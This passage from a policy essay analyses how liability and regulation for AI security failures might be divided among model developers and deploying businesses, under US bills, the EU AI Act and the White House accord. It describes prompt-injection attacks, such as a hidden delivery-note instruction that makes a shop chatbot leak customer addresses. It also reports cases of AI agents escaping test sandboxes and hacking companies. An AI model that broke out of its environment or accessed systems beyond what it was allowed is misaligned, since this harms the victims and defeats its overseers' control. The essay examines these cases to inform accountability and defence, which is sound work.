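Even the claim for a dangerous defect, which the bill calls strict liability, is milder than the tiger rule, because the claimant has to prove a defect. The bill does not define "unreasonably dangerous". Language models in general are vulnerable to hidden instructions. A court might call that a defect, or it might treat a weakness that all models share and the developer has documented as a known limit of the technology. Much of the bill's effect on prompt injection would depend on that decision. Claimants would get some help with proof in cases about careless design, because a court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened, even if nobody could say exactly what was wrong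 inside the model.

The bill mostly shields deployers from liability. A deployer becomes liable as a developer if it makes a "substantial modification" to the product, or if it causes harm by deliberately misusing the product against its intended purpose. It is also liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the reach of US courts. Otherwise, once a solvent developer is in the case, the court must dismiss the deployer at the deployer's request. If both contributed to the harm, each pays for its own share. The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit the developer's liability, which would help a small business that had to accept a large vendor's terms.

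The bill's sponsors may not want the result it would have in the delivery-note attack. The shop carelessly gave its chatbot access to every customer's address, but it would probably escape liability because it neither modified the product nor deliberately misused it. The software firm designed and coded the chatbot, so it is also a "developer" under the bill. The hundred customers could therefore sue this small firm as well as the company that trained the model, while the shop would have one less reason to restrict the chatbot's access.

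State law might still apply to the shop. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could give stronger protection. The bill would also cover harm from before its enactment, as long as the lawsuit began afterwards. That could compensate people who have already been harmed, but it cannot make past releases safer.

*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. Several Republican senators had similar worries a year later. Joni Ernst of Iowa told the September hearing that the country must not fall behind China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Liability could delay useful products, and the invented example above shows how. But the bill would also apply to Chinese developers in the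 American market, who could not deploy a product there until they had named a US resident to receive legal papers.

The bill has made little progress. In mid-2026, wtfvote.us' tracking page *AI LEAD Act* still listed the latest action as the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee, which happened the day it was introduced. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, it lapses and must be reintroduced.

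### Models that anyone can modify

Open-weight models are the hardest case for this view, because their developers have given up the control that justified holding them responsible. A developer cannot repair a downloaded copy or cut off a criminal who uses one. One could conclude that the developer should be held less responsible, since it can no longer prevent harm, or more responsible, since it released the model knowing that this was irreversible.

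The AI LEAD Act leans towards holding the developer of an open model liable for harm done with modified versions of it. The Act excuses a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but a change counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorised it nor could reasonably have anticipated it. Any developer that releases an open model would expect someone to remove its refusals to write malicious code, and many open licences permit modification outright. The exemption therefore probably wouldn't protect the developer where it most needed protection. The developer could still argue that the model wasn't defective when released, because the safeguards worked then. A claimant could reply that the model was defective because its safeguards were so easy to remove.

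A university or a small company facing that argument might well decide not to publish. People disagree about whether this would be a loss. According to 葉, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they say strengthen defence and increase transparency. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks such models are more likely to do the opposite. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Nvidia makes the chips that run these models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The danger is real. The British security company Mindgard got Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

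The bill could also have the opposite of its intended effect when a model's developer is Chinese. If an American business used the model and the courts could not reach the developer, the business would have to pay what the developer would have owed. This may be fair, since the business chose a supplier that nobody could sue, but it would also steer cautious businesses towards large American vendors.

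Legislators could soften the effect by dividing liability for harm according to where the dangerous ability came from. The publisher would answer for what the model could do on release, including what it could do with its safeguards removed, and whoever trained it further would answer for what they added. Small models with little ability to do harm would then expose their publishers to little liability. Courts would need reliable tests of what a model could do before and after further training, and the parties would argue about those tests.

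### Developers as competitors of their customers

Liability could also change which companies sell AI products. A developer that has to pay when other companies' products fail can raise its prices, supervise those companies more closely, or stop supplying them and sell finished products itself. Selling the finished product lets it control the risk and keep the whole profit. The online shop would then buy its chatbot directly from the model developer, and the small software firm would lose its business.

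That might make safeguards easier to coordinate, but it would leave the market dependent on even fewer suppliers and give the shop less choice. A developer would have less reason to move in if it could recover money from a customer whose carelessness caused the damage. The AI LEAD Act explicitly lets a deployer recover money from a developer, but it gives developers no equivalent right. If both are legally at fault, the bill limits each to its own share of the liability, but a deployer that was merely careless with its settings may not count as at fault.

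### The Hawley–Murphy bill on hacking by agents

The proposal Hawley made with the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy in autumn 2026 starts from criminal law. Ohm told the Senate that OpenAI's incident reports from the summer would read like a criminal indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) quotes this remark and explains why it does not describe current law. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in.

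Lawyers disagree about how much that protects developers. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not bring charges under the current statute. Elimu Kajunju, a cybersecurity attorney, thinks that only the first company this happened to could plausibly say it did not know, and that developers can hardly claim surprise after several incidents.

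The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend that statute. As 葉 describes it, a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put in reasonable safeguards against hacking. An operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, would be liable only if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage. The bill would also let the US and state attorneys general prosecute developers and operators. Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

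This puts the wider duty on the developer, but it is not strict liability, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing. The condition about knowledge would rarely protect a leading developer, since such companies test their models for hacking skill. Most cases would depend on which safeguards are "reasonable", and courts have no settled practice to consult for an agent that escapes from a test environment. Roll Call reported that Hawley had described the plan as liability for "reckless design", which would be harder to prove than a lack of reasonable safeguards. The difference matters because the penalties include prison.

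Reports also differ on whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they planned to. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill would lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passed it first.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, proposed a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). In September, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A duty confined to catastrophes would not help the hundred customers whose addresses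 leaked, who would still have to seek a remedy from the shop, its software firm or the courts of their own state.

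## The view that deploying businesses should carry most of the responsibility

The opposite view places most of the responsibility on the business that deploys an AI system. A language model can leak an address or refund an order only after a business has connected it to a database or a payment system and let strangers talk to it. On this view, an online shop should answer for most of what its chatbot does, and the model developer only for exceptional failures, such as concealing a weakness it knew about. Schneier's proposal to treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it and Microsoft's wording on prompt injection both fit this view.

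### What the deployer decides

The deployer chooses the task, and the task largely determines how much a mistake can cost. The shop could use the same model to write product descriptions or to approve refunds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraudsters send the refund chatbot 1,000 messages a year containing hidden instructions, and that the model follows them in one of every 100 messages. If the chatbot can refund up to $2,000 at a time, the shop can expect to lose up to $20,000 a year. Halving the model's error rate, which is up to the developer, would reduce that to $10,000. The shop could reduce it to $500 by capping automatic refunds at $50, without knowing anything about the model.

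Businesses cannot cap every harm this way. If a pharmacy's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the advice itself can cause the harm, and the pharmacy has no permissions to restrict that would prevent it, short of barring the chatbot from discussing doses. The case for deployer responsibility is therefore stronger for systems that take actions than for systems that only talk.

The deployer also knows the setting. A request for a hundred customers' addresses is alarming if it comes from a shopper but routine if it comes from the warehouse. The wording may be identical, so a developer cannot train the model to tell the two requests apart from the text alone. The shop has to tell the system who is asking and what that person may see, because only the shop has that information.

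If an employee pastes customer complaints into a chatbot that the shop never approved, the request looks ordinary to the chatbot's developer. The shop can forbid the practice, block the website or, probably more usefully, provide an approved tool that does the job as well. Some large companies are also building supervision for AI agents. Kell (2026), in *AI agents are going rogue*, names Cisco, Intuit, Workday and ServiceNow as companies adding layers of oversight to monitor and contain them. All four are technology companies, so they are a poor guide to what a furniture retailer or a dental practice does.

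Finally, the deployer deals directly with the people who may be hurt. The shop's customers gave their addresses to the shop. Most could not name the company that trained the model, and they had no say in choosing it. If the law sent them to the developer first, they would have to find out how the shop built its chatbot before they could complain.

Supporters can also argue that holding deployers responsible would put pressure on developers. A shop that expects to pay for the damage from leaks has a reason to ask for test results and avoid models that are easy to trick. But to act on this, it needs results it can compare and a better supplier to switch to. Most prominent agents rely on three families of models, so the shop may find that every supplier has the same weakness.

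### The exchange at Reuters NEXT

Business leaders at the Reuters NEXT conference in New York in December 2026 disagreed about how to divide responsibility for criminals' AI-assisted attacks on companies. A company can be the victim of such an attack even if it doesn't use AI itself. According to a Chinese news digest, 中财网's *AI网络攻击激增 企业高管质疑科技巨头责任归属* (2026), AI-assisted hackers had broken into the websites of more than 100 companies within a few weeks.

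The chief executive of the parcel company UPS said that businesses have a duty to protect data. UPS holds 70 petabytes, or 70 million gigabytes, and she accepted that the company is responsible for it if something goes wrong. She was talking about attacks from outside, but her remark is also relevant to businesses that deploy AI, because the duty does not depend on how the intruder got in. A customer whose address leaks is no better off if the thief used an AI model or tricked the company's chatbot than if he guessed a password.

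However, she also thought that AI laboratories should share responsibility with businesses for the cost of security, and that the solution would depend on the case. Her position therefore differs from the view that deploying businesses should carry most of the responsibility.

The chief executive of the food company Kraft Heinz put more weight on developers. He wanted them to take greater responsibility and wanted smarter regulation in place of self-regulation, as 新浪财经's *卡夫亨氏首席执行官就人工智能发表看法* (2026) reported from the conference. But according to 中财网, he was unsure who should ultimately pay for cyberattacks, which is a separate question from who should do more to prevent them.

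The UPS chief executive also said that companies might once have taken seven days to fix a software flaw, and that seven days is now far too long. Both sides can cite this. Only UPS can install updates on its own machines, so any delay is its own failing, whatever made attackers faster. But faster attackers force every company to spend more on defence, including those that have never bought an AI product. If AI models are the reason attackers are faster, the models' developers have imposed that cost on businesses that had no say in releasing them.

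Google's head of infrastructure replied, in effect, that the same technology helps defenders, because AI can find and repair flaws faster and mathematical verification can establish that software is safe. This is a good reason to expect the cost of defence to fall eventually, but it does not settle who should bear that cost in the meantime. A company also still has to obtain the tools and install the repairs.

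### Is a model like a computer?

A Google representative at the conference compared the question with whether computer makers are responsible for crimes that people commit with their machines. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Компанії сперечаються, хто має платити за збитки від AI-атак* (2026) reports the comparison without quoting it. The comparison has an obvious appeal, because hardly anyone thinks a laptop's manufacturer should refund the money when a fraudster uses the laptop to empty somebody's bank account.

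American hacking law gives the comparison some support. InternetUA notes that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not provide for civil claims over negligence in developing software or hardware. A business suing a developer for negligence would have to show that the developer had a duty of care, took too little care and thereby caused the loss. But this is the present law, and the speakers were discussing what developers ought to be responsible for.

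People have good reason to excuse the laptop maker, because it cannot see what the buyer is doing and usually cannot stop the buyer. How far those reasons apply to AI depends on how the developer supplies its model.

| Supplier | Can it see the use? | Can it stop a user? | Can it change the product afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer maker | Usually not | Usually not | Through updates, if the owner installs them |
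| Developer of a model that users download | No | No | Only by publishing a new version |
| Developer whose model runs on another company's cloud | Often not | Only with the platform's help | By supplying the platform with a new version |
| Developer that hosts its own model | Yes, as far as its terms allow | Yes | Yes |

The comparison fits a downloaded model fairly well, but it fits a hosted one badly because the developer runs every request itself, on machines it owns or rents, and can close an account in the middle of an attack. A closer comparison might be a company that hires out a van with a driver. Nobody expects the driver to open every box, but the driver should refuse to take customers to another bank if they appear to have just robbed one.

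The computer comparison also leaves out that a model, even a downloaded one, contributes skills that a laptop does not, such as breaking into a website.

Still, a developer that can monitor its users will not necessarily recognise a crime. A security tester working for a company may ask a model for exactly the same help as a criminal. The amount spent would not reveal much either. InternetUA attributes the attacks on more than 100 websites to one person using commercially available models, at an estimated few tens of dollars for each successful break-in. The total is a few thousand dollars, which plenty of legitimate customers spend. If the attacker divided the work among several developers' models, each developer would have seen only part of it. The power to monitor users and switch off their access therefore supports a duty to look for signs of misuse and act on them, but not a duty to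 pay for every crime.

The developer's means of shutting off the shop's chatbot are also crude. The developer may see the shop as a single customer with thousands of conversations, and closing that account would cut off every shopper. The shop can block the one person attacking it, or turn off address lookups for an afternoon and leave the rest running. The deployer therefore has better control, even though the developer hosts the model.

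The comparison does not help when the developer runs the model for its own purposes. Geller (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, traced the break-ins to the same test-environment defects that had caused problems for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Google was in the position of the computer's owner, so under Schneier's rule it would be responsible, just as OpenAI would be.

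*Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) quotes Jack Nelson, security chief and a senior lawyer at the software company Ivanti, on a tiger owner who fails to lock the cage. The owner did not intend the tiger to do harm but knew that it could, and so is responsible for the missing lock. Kahn's tiger owner, by contrast, is liable even if the cage was locked. Nelson would not quite call AI models tigers without locks, but he thinks the comparison is a decent framework.

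Nelson was talking about developers, but the test also applies to deployers. Prompt injection is a well-known weakness. A business that knows about it and still connects a public chatbot to every customer's record has also failed to contain a known danger, even if another company built the model.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the Canadian case about bereavement fares, is a simple example of a deployer being held responsible to its customer. If the tribunal had accepted that the chatbot was a separate entity, the passenger could only have claimed against a piece of software, which has no money and cannot appear in court. The tribunal instead ordered the airline to pay, so the loss did not fall on the passenger, the only party with no control over the chatbot.

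The decision settled only the dispute between the passenger and the airline, not how an airline and its suppliers should share such a loss. If an outside firm had built the chatbot and promised that its answers would match the airline's policy, the airline might have a good claim against that firm for the $812.02. The claim would probably fail if the airline had given the firm an out-of-date policy. The passenger should get the same money from the airline in either case, so we cannot tell from an order to pay him which company was at fault. Fault between the companies usually depends on their contract.

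The case also involved wrong information, and a security failure can differ in ways that matter legally. The passenger got a wrong answer directly from the chatbot. In the delivery-note attack, a stranger set out to trick the shop's chatbot, and the hundred customers may never have used it. The shop can't sensibly claim that its chatbot is a separate party, but it might argue that it took reasonable care and that a criminal caused the leak. The passenger's case doesn't settle whether that argument would work, because that depends on the law that protects the customers' addresses.

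### Deployers that cannot inspect the model

The main objection to deployer responsibility is that many deployers are much smaller and less capable than the companies that supply them. UPS can employ specialists to test an agent before it goes live. A small online shop has perhaps six employees, none of whom can examine a model's weights, and the developer would not share the weights anyway. Even careful testing would soon be out of date, because the developer can replace a hosted model with a new version that behaves differently. It seems unfair to hold the shop responsible for a product that it cannot inspect or keep from changing.

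The best reply is that the shop does not need to understand the model to limit what it can do. If the chatbot's database account can read only the logged-in customer's parcel status, no hidden instruction can extract a hundred addresses through it, even if the model follows the instruction. People often take such precautions with things they cannot inspect. A shop owner, for example, may keep the key to the safe until she knows a new cashier better.

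The reply has limits. The shop may not know how to restrict a database account, and would then depend on the small software firm to do it and to say truthfully that it has. Some systems also need broad access to be useful. The shop's staff assistant would be safe if it could see only one order, but it would not be worth having. For such systems, the shop can require a person to approve each outgoing email, which takes time, or accept the risk.

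A business can also decline to deploy the system. Defenders of deployer responsibility regard this as decisive, since nobody forces a business to put a chatbot between itself and its customers. They can argue that a business that cannot tell whether a system is safe has a good reason to wait, and that one that deploys it anyway to save on wages has chosen to take a risk with other people's data. This argument is persuasive when a business chooses to buy an AI agent, but less so when a vendor adds one to software the business already uses. If a shop's accounting software gains an AI assistant in a routine update, already switched on and connected to the customer records, the vendor rather than the shop has decided to deploy it.

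Declining to adopt AI also doesn't protect a business from the attacks that executives discussed at Reuters NEXT, because in those attacks criminals are the ones using the model. The business must still guard its data, as UPS accepts it must guard its own. But the argument that businesses bring the danger on themselves by adopting AI doesn't apply to one that never adopted it.

Size is also a poor guide to how much responsibility a deployer should carry. A clinic with six employees may hold more sensitive records than a furniture chain with 6,000. If small deployers had lighter duties, the clinic's patients would have weaker protection for no reason they could see when they registered. A fairer rule might require the same protection for the same kind of data, but let small businesses provide it by simpler means, such as buying a finished product with narrow permissions. The vendor would then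 have to make those permissions the default, because the clinic is unlikely to change the settings itself.

Under Nelson's test, a deployer is more at fault the more it knew, so each weakness that a developer discloses moves some responsibility to its customers. That is reasonable if the warning gives a six-person shop a clear instruction it can follow, such as never to give a public chatbot access to the full customer table. It is less reasonable if the developer mentions prompt injection somewhere in 200 pages of technical documentation and later cites that as a warning, because the shop cannot do the developer's risk analysis.

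## What regulators should do: binding rules or voluntary commitments

Whether developers or deployers are mostly responsible for AI security, somebody has to make them act on it. Supporters of binding rules want the state to set security duties before harm occurs. Their opponents think that voluntary commitments, backed by existing laws, protect people well enough and let companies improve their products quickly.

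Supporters of binding rules argue that money cannot undo some harms. Nobody can retrieve copied model weights or a hundred leaked addresses, so a penalty afterwards comes too late for the people affected. Supporters also deny that rules have to slow companies down. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," says Mark Beall, who runs the AI Policy Network, an AI safety group, in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026).

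Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, argue that existing liability laws would keep companies careful better than new rules would (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks companies have a commercial reason to make their products safe. "Safety is how trust is earned," he said at the White House (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). That incentive works only if customers can tell a secure product from an insecure one. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a September 2026 poll in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, but worry about AI companies in general doesn't give customers a reason to leave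 a particular one.

Companies are divided over binding rules, and so is the US government. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a blueprint in June 2026 for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. The administration issued two directives on AI security the same month. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) interprets them as a turn towards caution after a year of giving companies relative freedom. But the White House (2026) has proposed a policy framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator.

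### How the EU AI Act divides security duties

The European Union has the most developed binding rules. Its AI Act divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

| Role under the Act | Who that is in the shop's case | Main security duties | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Model developer | Give those who build on the model the information they need. For the most capable models, also assess and reduce systemic risks and protect the model itself | Yes |
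| Provider of a high-risk system | Software firm, if the system were high-risk | Design for appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and make human oversight possible | No |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | The shop, on the same condition | Follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, suspend it if serious risks appear | No |

"Systemic risk" means a danger that comes from the most advanced models and could seriously affect public safety or the EU market. Under a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, providers of these models must always assess four such dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. A provider that follows the code can presume that it complies with the Act.

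For everyone except model developers, most duties depend on whether the system is "high-risk". A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A chatbot that tracks parcels meets neither condition, so the Act's cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems wouldn't have covered the delivery-note attack. EU data protection law would still require the shop to keep its customers' addresses secure.

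A company's role can change with the system's purpose. If the shop began using its chatbot to rank job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties, because recruitment is one of the eight areas. Under a 2026 amendment, the software firm would then have to give the shop technical documentation, describe the chatbot's known limitations and failures, and provide access for testing. But the firm would not have to do any of this if it had "clearly specified" that customers should not adapt its system for high-risk use. Cautious vendors will presumably put that restriction in every contract. A shop that ignored it would have little ground for complaint, but it would have a provider's duties without a right to the help it needs to perform them.

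Another gap concerns human oversight. The provider must design a high-risk system so that a person can oversee it, but it can leave some of the measures to the deployer. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to put those measures in place. If a software firm recommends that a member of staff approve each rejection of a job applicant, and the shop skips this because it is tedious, it is unclear whether the shop breaks the law. This omission seems strange, since the shop is closest to what the system does.

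The Act also relies on companies' own judgement. No authority approves an AI system before it goes on sale, and in most cases the provider decides which risk category applies and whether its product complies. Choosing the category can be difficult. Experts who tried to classify 106 uses of AI could not settle the category for nearly 40% of them. The code of practice likewise lets model providers choose the safeguards they consider appropriate, if they justify the choice.

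This differs from self-regulation because the authorities can act against a company that judges badly. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can demand documents, restrict or withdraw a model and impose fines. National authorities have similar powers over high-risk systems. If the shop's recruitment tool failed, a national authority would examine the tool and the AI Office would examine the model. If one company had made both, the AI Office would handle the whole matter. The rejected applicants could complain to the national authority, but they could not sue under the Act itself and would need to rely on another law.

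### What applied in Europe in December 2026

The 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type. A major reason for the delay was that the technical standards meant to define "appropriate" cybersecurity were late. The duties on model providers have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

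At the end of 2026, the Act's binding security duties fell almost entirely on model developers. This happened because the standards were late, not because of a view that developers should carry most of the responsibility.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers products with digital elements, including connected devices and most software that people install. Manufacturers must design these products securely, sell them without known exploitable weaknesses and with secure default settings, and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. These duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the first of the postponed AI Act duties. Only the duties to report exploited weaknesses and serious incidents had begun by December 2026.

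The rule on default settings could matter a lot for AI. Accounting software would be hard to call secure by default if a routine update switched on an AI assistant with access to every customer record. But the regulation mostly excludes online services that are not part of a product, so it probably would not cover the shop's website chatbot.

Britain has set out many of the same duties in a voluntary code. The government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, has 13 principles that run from secure design to the disposal of old data and models. It gives separate tasks to developers, the businesses that operate AI systems and the people who control the data. The ETSI standard on baseline security for AI grew out of this code. Like CoSAI's framework, the code could influence contracts and court decisions. It also gives a six-person shop something specific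 to ask its software firm, which most small deployers lack.

### The White House accord of September 2026

American policy relies much more on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with OpenAI's president and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump has ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

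The companies committed themselves to four layers of control. The first, according to The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is a set of internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. These controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the board of directors receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

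All this applies to companies that train and deploy the most advanced models, so it places no duties on the shop or its software firm. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly drafted the accord, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting without signing it (Stan, 2026, *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*). The accord therefore doesn't cover two of the largest companies that run AI models for other businesses.

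The accord had no deadlines until the signatories met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by the end of 2026. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, but there is no deadline for completing an audit. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026), the companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January.

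The accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reported. Trump called it "morally binding". A breach might not become known, because none of the four layers involves sending the auditor's findings to the government or publishing them.

A signatory that broke the accord could still face indirect consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has treated broken privacy promises as deception. It might treat a broken security promise the same way, though nobody has tested this with the accord. WebIndia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) also quotes the signatories as accepting that it might one day make sense to turn their commitments into law. A company that flouted the accord would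 make such a law more likely for itself and its competitors. The threat of legislation is probably the accord's main source of pressure, and it depends on whether companies believe that Congress would pass such a law.

The arrangement could also become stricter without a new statute. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers already have such a body, FINRA, which can fine and expel its members under a federal regulator's supervision. An AI body with those powers would come close to binding regulation. If it could only publish advice, it would add little to the regular meetings the companies have already agreed to hold.

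### Relying on the laws that already exist

The administration says that companies have obligations beyond their voluntary commitments, because they must also obey existing law and pay for damage they cause. Trump wants the Justice Department to step in if models get out of control. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, Trump's AI task force told companies that it would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs, but it did not specify the consequences. The task force formally began work the following week, starting a 120-day period to decide how the government should handle the technology. It did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s AI task force starts work* (2026).

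In November the Justice Department created a task force to ensure that AI is not "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad" (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*). That wording describes a criminal who misuses a model better than it describes a developer whose own agent escapes from a test.

The administration is threatening companies with existing laws that may not apply to them, and nobody knows how much those laws require. Legal experts told Eastland that current cybersecurity and product liability law may be too weak, and that courts have few precedents on who pays for a rogue agent's damage or how careful a developer has to be. Liability under the main hacking statute, for example, depends on what the defendant knew.

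Even clear liability law works better for some harms than others. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability is better when companies know more about a risk than regulators do, and that rules are better when victims are unlikely to sue or companies could not pay for the damage. Suppose each of the hundred customers in the delivery-note attack loses $40 worth of time to fraudulent calls. The losses total $4,000, but no one hires a lawyer over $40, so the threat of a lawsuit will not make the shop careful. But a regulator could easily write a rule that a public chatbot may read only the logged-in customer's records.

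A developer training a frontier model knows far more than any official about what might go wrong. That is a reason to rely on liability, unless the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay. Liability is therefore too weak a safeguard against catastrophe, and regulators know too little to prevent one themselves. This may be why some members of Congress have proposed emergency powers.

### Two House bills

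The AI Kill Switch Act is the stricter of two proposals that fall between the positions. Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Developers would have to be able to suspend accounts, cut off users, stop a model's operations and shut the system down completely. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to act against a system that could cause catastrophic harm, starting with milder steps such as slowing the model or limiting access.

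The bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems. It sets few rules for how developers train or test a model, which avoids much of the concern that officials lack expertise. But a shutdown order helps only after somebody has noticed the danger, and it cannot stop people from running copies of a model they have already downloaded.

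The penalties also favour the largest companies. A developer that defied a shutdown order could owe up to $20 million a day, which is about two weeks' revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold but only three and a half hours' revenue for one that makes $50 billion a year. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem because its maximum fine for model providers rises with their turnover and can reach 3% of it.

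The Stop Rogue AI Act is aimed at organisations that deploy agents. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, announced it on 3 September. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, NIST would have a year to write standards on how to test agents, monitor them and keep logs that nobody can alter. Organisations would also be expected to keep a current inventory of their agents.

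These standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. Government purchasing can also change what other customers get, because a vendor that builds tamper-proof logs for a federal agency may find it cheaper to include them in every version than to maintain two products. The online shop might then get the logs without asking for them. Vendors that never sell to the government would not face this pressure.

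Neither bill would be easy to pass. Axios reported in September that AI bills had made little progress in that session of Congress, and that American officials were urging other G20 countries to avoid heavy regulation of AI. Like the Senate's liability bills, both will expire in January 2027 if they haven't passed. Democrats, who won both houses in November, could reintroduce them, but Trump would still have to sign them or Congress would have to override his veto.

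### Whether regulators know enough

Critics of binding rules doubt that public authorities have the staff to write and enforce good ones. Staffing at the EU's AI Office gives this doubt some support. The office reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, short of its goal of 140, and they included lawyers, economists and policy analysts as well as technical specialists. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit alone. By comparison, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has 30 people working almost entirely on the dangers of agents.

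Pay is part of the explanation. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base salaries for technical roles, converted to US dollars:

| Employer | Base pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, with some roles above $724,000 |

The company pay figures are rough, because some come from websites where employees report their own pay, but the gap is far too large to be explained by inaccurate reporting. The AI Office also hires slowly, under the Commission's general employment rules, and it is unclear where the office will get the computing power to test large models.

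The British figures suggest that governments can pay and equip their specialists better if they choose to. Britain's institute pays more than its European counterpart and has priority access to national supercomputers. But it has weaker powers than the European body and cannot fine a developer or withdraw a model.

The expertise a regulator needs depends on the rule. An inspector with ordinary database skills could check in an afternoon whether a shop's chatbot can read every customer's address. Judging whether a new model's safeguards against hacking are adequate takes specialists, time and a lot of computing power. The objection that regulators lack qualified staff is therefore strongest against rules for frontier models, which are the ones Europe already has in force.

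The voluntary approach needs experts too. Auditors under the White House accord would come from the same small pool, and their clients would choose and pay them. Under liability law, a judge who has never tested a model might make the final decision on whether a developer took reasonable care. The judge would have months to hear evidence from both sides about a failure that has already happened, which is easier than predicting one, but this helps only with failures that end up in court.

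### Whether rules age too fast

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before businesses began using AI agents widely. Legislators added the provisions on general-purpose models late in the negotiations. The first duties for high-risk systems will begin more than six and a half years after the proposal.

Some of the Act's requirements already fit AI agents badly. Providers are expected to state how accurate a system is, which makes sense for software that recognises images. But an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to weigh need against fairness and local policy, so there is no list of correct answers to measure it against. The Act also calls for a stop button or something similar that halts a system in a safe state. If the shop's staff assistant has already emailed the customer list to a stranger, stopping it does not restore a safe state.

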